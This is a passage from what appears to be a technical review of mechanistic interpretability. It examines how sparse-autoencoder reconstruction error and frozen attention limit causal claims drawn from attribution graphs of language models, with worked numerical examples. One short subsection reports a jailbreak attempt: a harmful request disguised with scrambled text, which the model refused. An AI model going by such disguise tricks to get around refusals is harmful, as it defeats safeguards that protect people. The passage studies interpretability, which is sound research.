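Some omissions are deliberate, since a graph that kept every activation would be no easier to understand than the network. The theory of causal abstraction defines when a simple causal model is a faithful simplification of a detailed one. In Geiger and colleagues' version, each permitted intervention on the detailed model has a counterpart in the simple model. The simple model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if applying the counterpart always gives the same result as intervening on the detailed model and translating the outcome into the simple model's variables.

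The theory allows the translation to ignore some low-level variables altogether, which Geiger and colleagues describe as "forgotten". They call the removal of such variables marginalisation. As in latent projection, it links the parents of each removed variable directly to its children. They illustrate it with a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers:

Y₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

Y₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

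Y₃ = x₁ + x₂

Z = ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃)

For the inputs 3 and 5, the middle variables Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃ are 0, 2 and 8, and Z is 5. Marginalising Y₃ changes the last equation to Z = ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + x₁ + x₂), which still gives 5. Deleting Y₃ without adding links from x₁ and x₂ to Z gives ½(0 + 2) = 1.

A feature graph that leaves out the error and everything that passed through it resembles the deletion. Marginalising m in the worked example gives g = 0.5f + u + q, which keeps the true coefficient of f and adds arrows from u and q to g. A graph with only f → g is not an exact transformation, because g can vary while f stays the same. The theory of Geiger and colleagues leaves out probability, so the simple model has no noise term to account for this variation.

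Real dictionaries do not meet the exact standard. Geiger and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder with perfect reconstruction would translate activations into features without loss, but in practice reconstruction error is never zero, so autoencoders are only approximate transformations. That alone is no reason to reject them. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) argues that high-level models in science are generally only approximate abstractions.

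Geiger and colleagues measure how good an approximation is by comparing the results of the two routes over a chosen distribution of interventions and summarising the differences in one number. The choice of interventions can decide which model looks better. The following table gives the mean squared error of two simple models in the worked example. In the second row, the researcher replaces f with its value on an unrelated prompt and leaves m alone.

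| Test | Model g = 0.5f | Model g = 1.0f |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts, no change to f | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| f taken from an unrelated prompt | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The model with the biased coefficient predicts better on ordinary prompts, because f carries information about the missing m, but the model with the true coefficient predicts better when the researcher sets f independently of m. A circuit graph can therefore predict a network's normal behaviour well because its edges are confounded.

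### Four readings of the reconstruction error

Whether leaving out the error damages a graph depends on the error's role. If the error is a common cause of later features, leaving it out can create false edges between them, as it does for g₁ and g₂.

The error may instead be an omitted mediator. Suppose an earlier feature h changes the missed direction, so that m = h + q, and a later feature depends only on m. As with other omitted mediators, the arrow from h to the later feature is correct, but a researcher who traces effects only through captured features would find no path between them. If several later features depend on the error, it is also a common cause, like the circuit in the television example.

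Another possibility is that the dictionary already contains the right features but their recorded activity is wrong. A sparsity penalty pushes activities toward zero, so a feature whose true activity is 5 might be recorded as 4. The missing 1 is then in the error, along the feature's own direction. The edges are correct but their strengths are too low, and a search for new concepts in the error would find nothing.

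Mismeasurement can still produce false edges if it varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose a feature's true strength t has variance 1, its recorded activity is t plus independent noise of variance 1, and two later features each equal t plus their own independent noise of variance 1. The later features have a correlation of 1/2. Holding t constant would reduce the correlation to zero, but holding the recorded activity constant reduces it only to 1/3.

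Spirtes discusses a worse kind of mismeasurement from cholesterol research. Doctors first measured total cholesterol, the sum of one kind that causes heart attacks and another that prevents them, and they could not tell from it how much of each kind was present. A dictionary feature that mixes two of the model's directions would have the same fault.

Finally, the error may be fine detail that makes no difference. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) remarks that abstraction "almost by definition involves ignoring inessential differences". According to *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, combining low-level variables into one makes sense only if they work the same way under the permitted interventions. The reconstruction error can therefore be ignored only if activations with the same features but different errors lead to nearly the same later features and outputs.

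All of these may be true of different parts of the same error, because e is a vector with many dimensions. Each reading makes a prediction that researchers can test:

| Reading | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Common cause | Changing only the error moves several later features. Their correlation, given the captured features, disappears when the error is also held constant. |
| Omitted mediator | Changing an earlier feature changes the error. Holding the error at its original value removes part of the effect on later features. |
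| Mismeasurement | Better estimates of the existing features' activities shrink the error and its effects, with no new directions added. |
| Harmless detail | Exchanging errors between prompts with nearly the same features leaves later features and outputs almost unchanged. |

Correlations alone can't distinguish a missed direction from a mismeasured feature, since both leave later features correlated when the recorded ones are held constant. Telling them apart requires looking at which directions the error contains. A test of whether the error is harmless detail should also examine each prompt separately, because an error that raises the probability of an answer on some prompts and lowers it on others can have an average effect of zero.

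## What does the reconstruction error contain?

The reconstruction error biases the estimated effect of an earlier feature on a later one only if the error is correlated with the earlier feature and affects the later one. It can create a false edge between two later features just by affecting both. Researchers have measured the error's effect on model output much more directly than its correlation with named features.

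### How predictable is the error?

Engels and colleagues made the first detailed study of the error vector itself. They used public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage because dictionaries reconstruct these more easily than later ones. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions to 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

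The size of the error depends systematically on the text. A regression on the activation x generally explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in the error's squared length, though less in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the identity of the token or the number of active features, did much worse except in the earliest layers. Wider dictionaries also had large errors on mostly the same tokens as narrower ones.

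A linear readout can predict the squared length of some vectors. Suppose the error is a sum of two perpendicular directions, the first with strength 0 or 2 and the second with strength 0 or 3. Its squared length is then 0, 4, 9 or 13. A readout that multiplies the first strength by 2 and the second by 3, then adds the results, gives exactly these numbers. Engels and colleagues infer that the error consists largely of features the dictionary has not yet learned.

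A second regression predicted the error vector itself from x. Its R², the share of variance explained, ranged from 15% to 72% and fell as dictionaries became wider or used more active features. Engels and colleagues call the predicted part the linear error and the rest the nonlinear error. They checked whether the regression was only correcting reconstructions that were too short. If so, the predicted error would have pointed in the same direction as x, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.5.

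These percentages are averages over the coordinates of the error vector. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, points out that such an average can differ from the share of total variance explained. For example, suppose a regression explains 20% of a coordinate with variance 9 and 80% of a coordinate with variance 1. The average is 50%, but the regression explains only (1.8 + 0.8)/10 = 26% of the total variance.

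In the middle layers, widening the dictionary while keeping the number of active features fixed shrinks the linear error, but the nonlinear error remains a roughly constant fraction of the activation's variance. In the other layers that Engels and colleagues examined, the nonlinear error declined slightly.

They also trained new dictionaries separately on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error from a 16,000-feature dictionary, where the two parts were about equal in size. The dictionary for the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and its features scored about five percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. Both differences are modest. If the linear error consisted mainly of sparse features that a larger dictionary would learn, one might expect the new dictionary to explain more than 46% of its variance.

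The nonlinear error is the part of the dictionary's output x̂ that no linear function of x reproduces, with the sign reversed. This is because e = x − x̂ and x is a linear function of itself, so a linear regression of e on x can fail only on x̂. The nonlinear error need not contain nonlinear features of the model. An imperfect dictionary would usually have a nonlinear error even if every feature of the model were linear, because its encoder switches features on and off.

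### Effects on the model's predictions

Engels and colleagues tested the effect of each part of the error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They replaced x with its reconstruction while the model was running, which raised the model's cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. They then added back either the linear or the nonlinear error and measured how much of the increase disappeared. Each part removed an amount roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear error may have removed slightly more than its share.

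So on average, both parts of the error matter to the final prediction, but the test does not show which later features the error influences. The nonlinear error is the reverse of a distortion that the dictionary introduced into x̂, so adding it back removes the distortion. In a circuit graph, it therefore resembles a measurement error more than a missing concept.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether the error does more damage than its size would suggest. As Engels and colleagues recount, Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that reconstruction errors were "pathological". Replacing an activation with a dictionary's reconstruction hurt the model's predictions more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. Later that year, Heimersheim and Mendel, and then Lee and Heimersheim, compared the reconstruction with moving the activation along the difference between two randomly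 chosen activations, and the excess damage disappeared.

A plausible explanation is that real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and that the model responds mainly to changes in those directions, which a random direction mostly misses. The new comparison suggests that a reconstruction error affects the model about as much as a realistic activation change of the same size. This removes the evidence that reconstruction errors are unusually damaging, but they are no less of a concern for circuit graphs.

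In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) still used the random comparison, on OpenLLaMA-3B. The reconstruction changed the model's output probabilities about three times as much as a random change did, which is within the range of 2 to 4.5 times that Gurnee reported. Given the later work, this ratio is weak evidence that the error contains special missing structure.

### Does the error covary with named features?

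The whole activation predicts the error, but this does not establish whether any single feature does. Suppose a one-dimensional activation x takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and the dictionary has one feature f, which is active only when x = 2. The decoder and offset that minimise squared error give x̂ = 0.75f + 0.5.

| x | f | x̂ | Error e | Linear error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
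| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

A regression on x explains 25% of the variance in the error e, yet e has zero correlation with the features f. The linear error rises with f and the nonlinear error falls with it, and the two relationships cancel exactly. A high R² in the regressions of Engels and colleagues therefore does not imply that the error is correlated with the features.

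The cancellation depends on the prompts. If a circuit study used only prompts with x = 1 or x = 2, the error would fall by 0.5 whenever the feature became active. With only x = 0 or x = 2, it would rise by 0.5. The dictionary is the same in both cases, so researchers need to measure the covariation on the same prompts they use to build the graph.

The size of the error is even less informative. A feature that is active in difficult passages may coincide with longer error vectors, but the error could raise a later feature's input on half of those tokens and lower it on the rest. The feature would then predict the strength of the error's effect but not its direction, and a linear estimate would be unbiased.

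One experiment by Engels and colleagues comes closer to the required evidence. They predicted the error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from dictionary reconstructions of what feeds into that layer's activation: the previous layer's activation, an attention output and an MLP output. The reconstructions explained 6% to 10% of the overall error and 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error.

A reconstruction is a weighted sum of named features, so this result shows that the error covaries with features elsewhere in the network. The result comes from a single dictionary on general text, and it does not show which features covary with the error or why. Earlier features might change the later error, which would make the error an omitted mediator, or something else might affect both.

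The reconstruction at layer 20 explained 50% of the nonlinear error at that layer. Engels and colleagues warn that this figure may mislead because the nonlinear error is partly a function of the reconstruction. The two must covary, since the nonlinear error is a piece of the reconstruction with its sign reversed.

Claflin predicted the error from the activities of features in the same 50,000-feature dictionary. The prediction combined a linear part with a part based on products of feature activities. Together they reduced the reconstruction error by 23% on held-out text, and the linear part accounted for 95.5% of the correction's size.

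This apparent covariation probably has a simpler cause. A decoder that minimises squared error leaves no linear relationship between e and f on its training text, so a large linear correction suggests that the decoder was not optimal for the features in use. Claflin's comparison kept only the 250 most active features on each token and had an error of 0.37, while Claflin reports 0.136 for the dictionary before this comparison. Much of the correction may therefore come from known features that the comparison left out. Pruning a graph to its strongest features may cause the same problem, because the discarded features can covary with those that remain.

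### Do wider dictionaries remove the error?

If the error consisted only of features that a dictionary had no room for, widening the dictionary should eventually remove it. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) examined how reconstruction error falls as dictionaries grow, using GPT-2 small and GPT-4. A common formula for such trends is

error(n) = a · n^(−s) + floor,

where n is the number of features and a, s and the floor are constants fitted to the data. Including a floor above zero substantially improved the fit, although the researchers had not initially been sure that there should be one.

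They suggested that activations might contain unstructured material that resembles noise. Shi and colleagues describe a test of this idea that used artificial Gaussian noise of the same dimension as the activations. The exponent s was about 0.04 for the noise and 0.26 for GPT-2 small. If we ignore the floor, doubling the width would cut the error by about 3% for the noise and 16% for the model. The error from a noise-like component would therefore shrink so slowly that it could look like a floor over any practical range of widths.

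For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues give the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted as

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 · n^(−0.317).

This gives an FVU of about 31% for 16,384 features and 22% for about a million. Halving the part of the FVU above the 18.6% floor requires roughly nine times as many features. The floor is higher than the nonlinear error, so the curve implies that some linearly predictable error would also remain in an extremely wide dictionary.

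All of this extrapolates beyond the widths that anyone measured. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) fitted curves without a floor to dictionaries for text embeddings, vectors that summarise whole passages, and found values of s from 0.12 to 0.17. Embeddings may differ from activations inside a language model, but the comparison shows that such curves do not always need a floor. Shi and colleagues also note that no existing theory of superposition predicts the floor, since the relevant bounds concern linear decoding and the encoder of a sparse autoencoder is nonlinear.

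Additional dictionary elements can also go to concepts the dictionary already represents. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) analyses this possibility for features that lie on a curve or surface rather than along a single direction. Adding elements lets the dictionary describe such a shape more precisely, so training may favour refining common concepts over finding rare ones.

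In the model, the frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and the loss from representing a concept with n elements is proportional to n^(−β). The best allocation gives the i-th concept a number of elements proportional to i^(−γ), where γ = (1+α)/(1+β). If β is smaller than α, then γ is greater than 1, and most of the dictionary's elements represent the common concepts. The number of concepts with at least one element then grows as the total width to the power 1/γ. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, a dictionary ten times as wide represents only about 4.2 times as many concepts. The error could therefore decline slowly even if all the missing concepts were learnable.

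### Candidates for the missing content

Engels and colleagues propose a model with three components:

error = features not yet learned + dense structure + error introduced by the dictionary.

Here "dense" means anything in the activation that a small set of directions cannot describe. They suggest that the linear error consists mostly of missing features and dense structure, while the nonlinear error comes mostly from the dictionary. To check this, they made artificial activations from a dictionary's reconstructions and added known amounts of noise before and after encoding. Their estimates of the dense and introduced components correlated with the corresponding amounts of noise at 0.98 and 0.90. The method did not work as expected on sums of random directions, so its success depends on how closely the artificial vectors resemble real activations.

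Rare features are the simplest candidate. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an earlier finding that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, while a 34-million-feature dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) repeats an estimate that a dictionary may need a billion features to capture a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

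Shi and colleagues tested dictionaries with 3,200 features on artificial data with 3,200 known true directions. When some directions were much more common than others, two standard dictionary types explained 71% of the variance but closely matched only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them common. Reconstruction can therefore look fairly good while most rare features are missing. The directions in this test were drawn independently, and real concepts are probably not independent.

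A rare feature missing from the dictionary is likely to covary with features the dictionary has learned. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for London but none for Hackney, and the model represents Hackney in 10% of passages about London and nowhere else. If both representations are either on or off, regressing Hackney on London gives a slope of 0.1, so the estimated effect of the London feature on a later feature is too high by a tenth of Hackney's effect. In a study that compared prompts about Hackney with prompts about Paris, the slope would be 1, and the estimate would be too high by all of Hackney's effect.

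Multidimensional structure creates a different pattern, in which the error keeps falling as the dictionary gains directions. Shi and colleagues review evidence that models represent days of the week and months of the year on circles. A dictionary of single directions has to cover a circle with features that each detect one part of it. With one active feature, a point on a circle of radius 1 at angle θ from the nearest direction has a squared error of sin²θ. The maximum squared error is about 0.15 with eight evenly spaced directions and about 0.04 with sixteen. This decline supports Shi and colleagues' point that curvature alone does not produce an error floor.

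In this example, the error points to one side of the active feature for some days and to the other side for others. If the points are evenly distributed, these errors average out and have no correlation with the feature's activity. A study that used points on only one side could find a strong relationship between the error and the feature's activity. The error would also matter for any later feature that distinguishes neighbouring points on the circle.

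Claflin proposes that the error contains interactions between features. "Surprise" combined with "birthday" suggests joy, but with "diagnosis" it suggests anxiety, and a sum of separate features might miss the difference. Training a dictionary together with linear and product-based components reduced reconstruction error by 41% compared with a standard dictionary. Changing one interaction feature also affected emotional and formal vocabulary in a way that the two dimensions did not explain separately (p = 0.027).

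The evidence that interactions are a major part of the error is weak. The linear component alone reduced the distortion of the model's output probabilities by 50.9%, and both components together reduced it by 51.9%. Claflin also chose the interaction feature from 7,500 candidates because it responded strongly to the experimental conditions, so the result, which has a modest p-value, needs to be confirmed on other features. If interactions matter, they would covary with the features that take part in them, since the product of two features' activities is zero unless both are active.

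Finally, the reconstruction error may come from features that the dictionary already has but measures incorrectly. Sparsity penalties cause shrinkage, and Shi and colleagues also point to features that never become active. In a 2026 conference presentation, Zhang, Wang and Wang argue from a mathematical analysis that standard sparse autoencoders generally shrink or lose the true features unless those features are extremely sparse.

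The evidence for shrinkage in current dictionaries is less clear. Engels and colleagues found that Gemma Scope reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the original activations. But an unbiased reconstruction would also be shorter, because it leaves out part of the activation. If the error is perpendicular to the reconstruction and accounts for 20% of the activation's squared length, the reconstruction's length is √0.8, or about 89%, of the original. O'Neill and colleagues calculated the scaling factor that would best correct each dictionary's output and found almost no shrinkage in Gemma Scope. The overall length can still be right when one feature is too strong and another too weak.

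### Better encoders and specialised dictionaries

If poor encoding causes much of the error, a more careful encoder should reduce it without new decoder directions. Engels and colleagues tested this by keeping the decoder fixed and replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit, a greedy search for the features that best reconstruct each activation. With the same number of active features as the original encoder, gradient pursuit reduced total FVU by 3–5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged.

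This suggests that the available directions and the limit on active features cause most of the error, and that the original encoder's choices cause little of it. The improvement may also overstate the gain in accuracy. According to Shi and colleagues, a related kind of search can lower reconstruction error by exploiting overlaps between directions, without identifying the features that are present. A graph built from its output could have smaller error nodes but less accurate feature nodes.

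Training on a narrow subject has a larger effect. O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries on layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These dictionaries explained 15–20% more variance than comparable Gemma Scope dictionaries, and x predicted less of their error. The researchers conclude that a general dictionary leaves out medical features that a specialised one has room to learn.

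They also describe the remaining nonlinear error as smaller, but they report a higher nonlinear FVU for the medical dictionaries. That metric measures nonlinear error relative to the variance of the whole activation, so the medical dictionaries appear to have less total error but more nonlinear error.

Muhamed and colleagues specialised an existing dictionary for Gemma 2B by training it further on physics text. To assemble this text, they began with 9,200 tokens from physics papers and retrieved 13.9 million similar tokens from a general collection. They counted a word from a physics test set as covered if it was among the ten words that at least one feature promoted most strongly. The specialised dictionary covered a noticeably larger share of rare words than one trained further on the general collection. This supports the idea that general dictionaries lack rare concepts, although promoting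 a rare word is only indirect evidence that a feature represents the concept.

Specialised training also helps circuit studies because it minimises the decoder's error on text similar to the study's own prompts, so the error there should have little linear correlation with the features. However, the earlier example with two directions showed that the decoder can reduce this correlation by absorbing part of a missing direction. A smaller error means the graph leaves out less, but researchers would still need to test whether each feature measures only what its label describes.

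### Why "dark matter" figures are not interchangeable

Shi and colleagues found that published figures for "dark matter" measure three different quantities. The first is the fraction of activation variance that a dictionary leaves unexplained, the second is the weighted share of paths through an attribution graph that pass through error nodes, and the third is the share of prompts for which researchers did not find the resulting explanation satisfying. No formula converts one of these quantities into another.

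Figures for unexplained variance also need careful interpretation, because they depend on the model, the layer and the dictionary. A team at Anthropic reported that its dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which means an FVU of at most 35%. Comparing this figure with the 22% from the Gemma curve would not show which model had more undiscovered features.

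Shi and colleagues also describe a 2026 experiment that split a concept's activation vector into two parts. The first was a combination of 16 directions to which the model's output was especially sensitive, and it held a median of only 6–7% of the variance. When the researchers replaced this part with the matching part of another concept's vector, the second concept appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they replaced the remainder instead, it appeared there in only 5%. The experiment used proprietary models, and Shi and colleagues found no independent replication. If the result holds more widely, a dictionary with an FVU of 7% could still miss most of what determines an answer.

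## How do attribution graphs handle reconstruction error?

A graph of features can either omit the reconstruction error or represent it with separate nodes. Ameisen and colleagues gave it separate nodes, and several other groups have adopted their procedure. These nodes keep the error's effect separate from the direct effect of one feature on another, but the graph does not show what caused the error.

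### Building the local replacement model

The procedure starts from a trained cross-layer transcoder. The largest one for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures are 30 million features, 235 active and an error of 21.7%.

Substituting the transcoder's predictions for the MLP outputs gives a replacement model that runs on any text. Its errors build up from layer to layer, because each layer's features now read a residual stream that earlier errors have changed, whereas training used only the original model's activations. To get closer to the original, Ameisen and colleagues build a separate local replacement model for each prompt:

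1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. They replace the MLP layers with the transcoder.
3. They fix the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators at their recorded values.
4. At every layer and token position, they add the recorded reconstruction error to the transcoder's prediction as a constant.

An attention pattern is the set of weights that determines how much a head takes from each token position. The network divides each activation by a normalisation denominator, a measure of the activation's size, before a layer uses it. Both depend nonlinearly on the activations. Once they are constants, the only nonlinearity left is the threshold that determines whether each feature is active.

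The output of the MLP at layer ℓ is now ŷ(ℓ) + e(ℓ). The prediction ŷ(ℓ) responds to changes in earlier features, but the error e(ℓ) stays fixed at its recorded value.

### Why the outputs match exactly

On the prompt it was built for, the local replacement model reproduces every activation and output probability of the original model. Both models start from the same token vectors and use the same attention patterns, so the features at the first MLP layer receive the same input in both. Adding the error e = y − ŷ to the prediction ŷ gives the true MLP output y, so the next layer also receives the correct input. The same argument applies at every later layer.

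The match would be perfect regardless of the dictionary's quality. For example, if a transcoder's features never became active, it would predict zero everywhere and its errors would equal the full MLP outputs. The match is therefore no evidence that the features describe the model's mechanism. The earlier test without error terms, in which the most likely next token matched on half of the prompts, is more informative because a bad dictionary would have failed it.

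Ameisen and colleagues make the same point by comparing their construction to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point but becomes less accurate farther away. They add that even a transcoder with no error on its training text might compute the outputs differently from the model and fail on unfamiliar inputs. Their evidence about mechanisms comes from experiments that change features in the original model.

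### Feature edges and error edges

The graph has nodes for the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the network), the active features, the errors and the likely next tokens. Edges run from embeddings, features and errors to features and next tokens.

To find the edges into a target feature, the researchers propagate its encoder direction backwards through the fixed network. The residual stream passes this vector back unchanged, apart from scaling by the fixed normalization denominators. Each attention head along the way multiplies it by a fixed attention weight and a matrix. Summing the results over all routes back to layer ℓ at the source's token position gives a vector r(ℓ), the direction that the target effectively reads there. The sum excludes routes through the MLP layers because the features and errors already represent the MLP outputs.

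For a source feature at layer j and a target at a later layer k, the edge is

feature edge = a × [d(j) · r(j) + d(j+1) · r(j+1) + … + d(k−1) · r(k−1)],

where a is the source's activity and d(ℓ) is its decoder direction for layer ℓ. For an error at layer ℓ, the edge is

error edge = e(ℓ) · r(ℓ).

If a transcoder writes to only one layer, the sum in the feature edge formula has a single term. If attention is also not involved, the formula reduces to the rule of Dunefsky and colleagues, apart from the fixed denominator.

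A feature edge is an activity multiplied by a weight. The part of the weight that comes from paths bypassing attention is the same on every prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues could study how features connect across all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. An error edge has no such fixed part because the error vector can point in a different direction on every token, so an error edge measured on one prompt predicts little about error edges on other prompts.

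The edges into a feature add up to its input, apart from any constant offsets. The feature is active if this input is above its threshold. The graph therefore shows exactly how much input each feature received from each node on the one prompt it describes.

### Error nodes without parents

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. Ameisen and colleagues write that they "pop out of nowhere". In a causal model, a variable with no causes in the graph is called exogenous, and the model takes its value as given. Pearl's disturbances are exogenous variables.

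The reconstruction error depends on earlier layers because both the true MLP output and the transcoder's prediction do. Suppressing an earlier feature in the original model therefore usually changes the error, whereas in the local replacement model the error stays the same.

Attribution graphs treat the error as a constant for a practical reason. The error contains part of the MLP's nonlinear computation, which the transcoder was meant to bypass. Linear edges into the error would require approximating that computation, which could add mistakes to the graph. Without those edges, all the others stay exact.

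But Pearl's framework requires disturbances to be independent, and errors at different layers are unlikely to be. An error at one layer can directly affect errors at later layers, because the MLP output that the transcoder missed stays in the residual stream and enters the next MLP. Errors can also share a cause. Ameisen and colleagues observe that the residual stream grows in size from layer to layer, so a model has to keep amplifying information to prevent later additions from drowning it out. If a dictionary lacks a feature for that information, the errors at the layers that amplify it may all have the same cause.

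The finding of Engels and colleagues that named features elsewhere in the network partly predict a layer's error also counts against independence.

A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that an earlier feature u has variance 1 and affects the errors at two layers, whose amounts along the direction that a later feature reads are

e₁ = u + r₁

e₂ = u + r₂,

where r₁ and r₂ are independent and also have variance 1. If the later feature's input is e₁ + e₂, raising u by 1 raises it by 2, but the graph has no path from u to that feature. It shows two separate unexplained inputs, each with variance 2. Someone who took them to be independent would expect their sum to have variance 4, when it is actually 6.

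### The worked example as an attribution graph

The earlier example with f, m and g shows what an error node preserves and what it loses. Let u, p and q be captured features in an early layer. A later MLP layer computes f = u + p and m = u + q, and writes them along directions d₁ and d₂ respectively. The transcoder has a feature for f, with decoder direction d₁, but none for m, so the error is m d₂. A later feature g receives the input 0.5f + m, and u affects g only through f and m.

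Take a prompt on which u = 1, p = 1 and q = 0. Then f = 2, m = 1 and g = 2. The attribution graph contains these edges:

- u → f, with value 1
- p → f, with value 1
- f → g, with value 0.5 × 2 = 1
- error → g, with value 1

Both edges into g are correct. Regressing g on f alone doubled the effect of f, but here m has its own node, so the effect of f is 0.5 per unit.

However, the graph gives the wrong total effect for u. Raising u by 1 raises g by 0.5 through f and by 1 through m, so the total effect is 1.5. The graph includes only the 0.5 because no arrow leads from u to the error. The table compares the results of setting u to zero.

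| Case | f | m | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| u set to 0 in the original network | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| u set to 0 in the local replacement model | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

In this example the error is an omitted mediator between u and g, and two thirds of u's effect on g passes through it. Omitting the error can also reverse the sign of an effect. If g were 0.5f − m instead, raising u by 1 would lower g by 0.5, but the graph would show an effect of +0.5.

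The direct edge can also be misleading. If the decoder has absorbed part of the missing direction, as in the earlier calculation, it writes f along d₁ + 0.5d₂, and the error is zero on this prompt. The edge from f to g is now 1.0 × 2 = 2, and the error edge is 0. Both graphs sum to the correct input of 2, but this one attributes all of it to f. A small error node can therefore mean that a feature's edge includes the effect of a direction its label doesn't describe.

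The loss of upstream history is worst in long chains, because one missing feature is enough to stop the trace. Ameisen and colleagues call this "chain-breaking" and give it as a reason for using cross-layer transcoders. On a prompt asking which country has Copenhagen as its capital, a graph from per-layer transcoders contained a path through seven layers of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph replaced those features with ones at layer 1, leaving fewer links that could break.

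The cross-layer graph had a shorter path, but it left out the mutual reinforcement between Copenhagen and Denmark features that the per-layer graph showed. If this reinforcement also occurs in the original model, the cross-layer graph misrepresents the model's mechanism even where the graph's error nodes are small.

### Do error nodes restore causal sufficiency?

There is a good argument that attribution graphs account for reconstruction error by including it as error nodes. At every layer and position, the features and the error together make up the full MLP output. With the token embeddings and the fixed attention patterns, they determine everything that happens later on a given prompt. If two later features both depend on a direction missing from the dictionary, the graph has an arrow from the error node to each of them and no false arrow between them.

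The exemption for constant causes also seems to help, because the error is constant in a local replacement model. Even a graph that left out the error would therefore be causally sufficient.

However, the exemption applies only to the local replacement model, and most readers of an attribution graph want to know about the original network. In that network, the error varies between prompts and responds to changes in earlier features.

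Strictly speaking, the variables in a full graph are sufficient for the original network too, but the arrows are wrong. The tokens, which are in the graph, are the ultimate causes of every error, yet no arrow leads from them or from earlier features to any error node. Across prompts, error nodes will therefore correlate with features and with one another in ways that the graph's arrows do not account for, so the causal Markov condition fails. Adding arrows into the error nodes might fix this, but adding more nodes would not.

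The other difficulty is that nobody can interpret the error nodes. A feature node represents an amount along one direction, but an error node represents a whole vector that may contain several missing concepts. Suppose an error has independent components along d₂ and d₃, and one later feature depends only on the d₂ component while another depends only on the d₃ component. The graph shows both features depending on the same error node, although they have no common cause in it. The node shows where an unexplained input entered the network, but not whether two of its effects have the same source.

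Completeness also applies only to the full graph, which is too large to study. With the default settings, pruning leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues then group the interesting features into simplified diagrams. They acknowledge that the resulting circuits are only partial descriptions, because of the error nodes and because the diagrams leave out many features.

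Error nodes keep a missed direction out of the calculation of a direct edge, provided that the features measure what their labels describe. But a claim about where a behaviour began depends on how the errors arose, so error nodes alone can't support it.

### A refusal with no visible origin

Ameisen and colleagues report a case in which a user disguised a harmful request with scrambled text and the model refused. The graph showed refusal-related features active where the model's reply begins, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace which part of the request had triggered the refusal.

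They suggest that the transcoder did badly because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. A single example cannot show how often this happens, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, attribution graphs are least informative on unusual inputs. The local replacement model for this prompt would still reproduce the refusal perfectly, so an exact match with the original model's output does not guarantee that the graph explains the behavior.

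### Attention as a second omission

The attention patterns in the graph are constants too, although the original network computes them from its activations. The graph therefore shows what information moves from one token to another but not why it moves.

Suppose a head copies a value of 5 from an earlier token with an attention weight of 0.8, so it contributes 4 to a later feature. Suppose also that a third feature, k, directs the head to that token, and that without k the weight would be 0.1 and the contribution 0.5. In the original network, k is responsible for 3.5 of the 4, but the attribution graph assigns all 4 to the earlier token and none to k.

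Ameisen and colleagues give two real examples. In one, a prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with the word "Aunt". Models complete such text by attending to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" but does not show the role of "Aunt". In the other, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but does not show how the model identified that option as correct. The researchers found many cases in which this limitation made their graphs essentially useless.

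Frozen attention is harder to notice than reconstruction error. An error node shows how much of a feature's input is unexplained, but the attention pattern has no node and appears only inside the edge weights. A graph with no reconstruction error could therefore still omit the decisive step, if that step is the computation of the attention pattern.

The two omissions also interact. Attention heads compute their patterns from the whole residual stream, including what the transcoder missed, so an error can affect a later feature by changing these patterns. It can also affect the feature by changing the normalisation denominators, which depend on the size of the whole activation. An error edge includes neither effect, so it can understate or overstate how much the error matters.

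Attribution graphs also omit inactive features by default. Ameisen and colleagues found a set of "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the model recognises a name. Explaining why the model answers a question then requires explaining why those features are inactive, but the default graph doesn't show them.

### How other researchers treat the error

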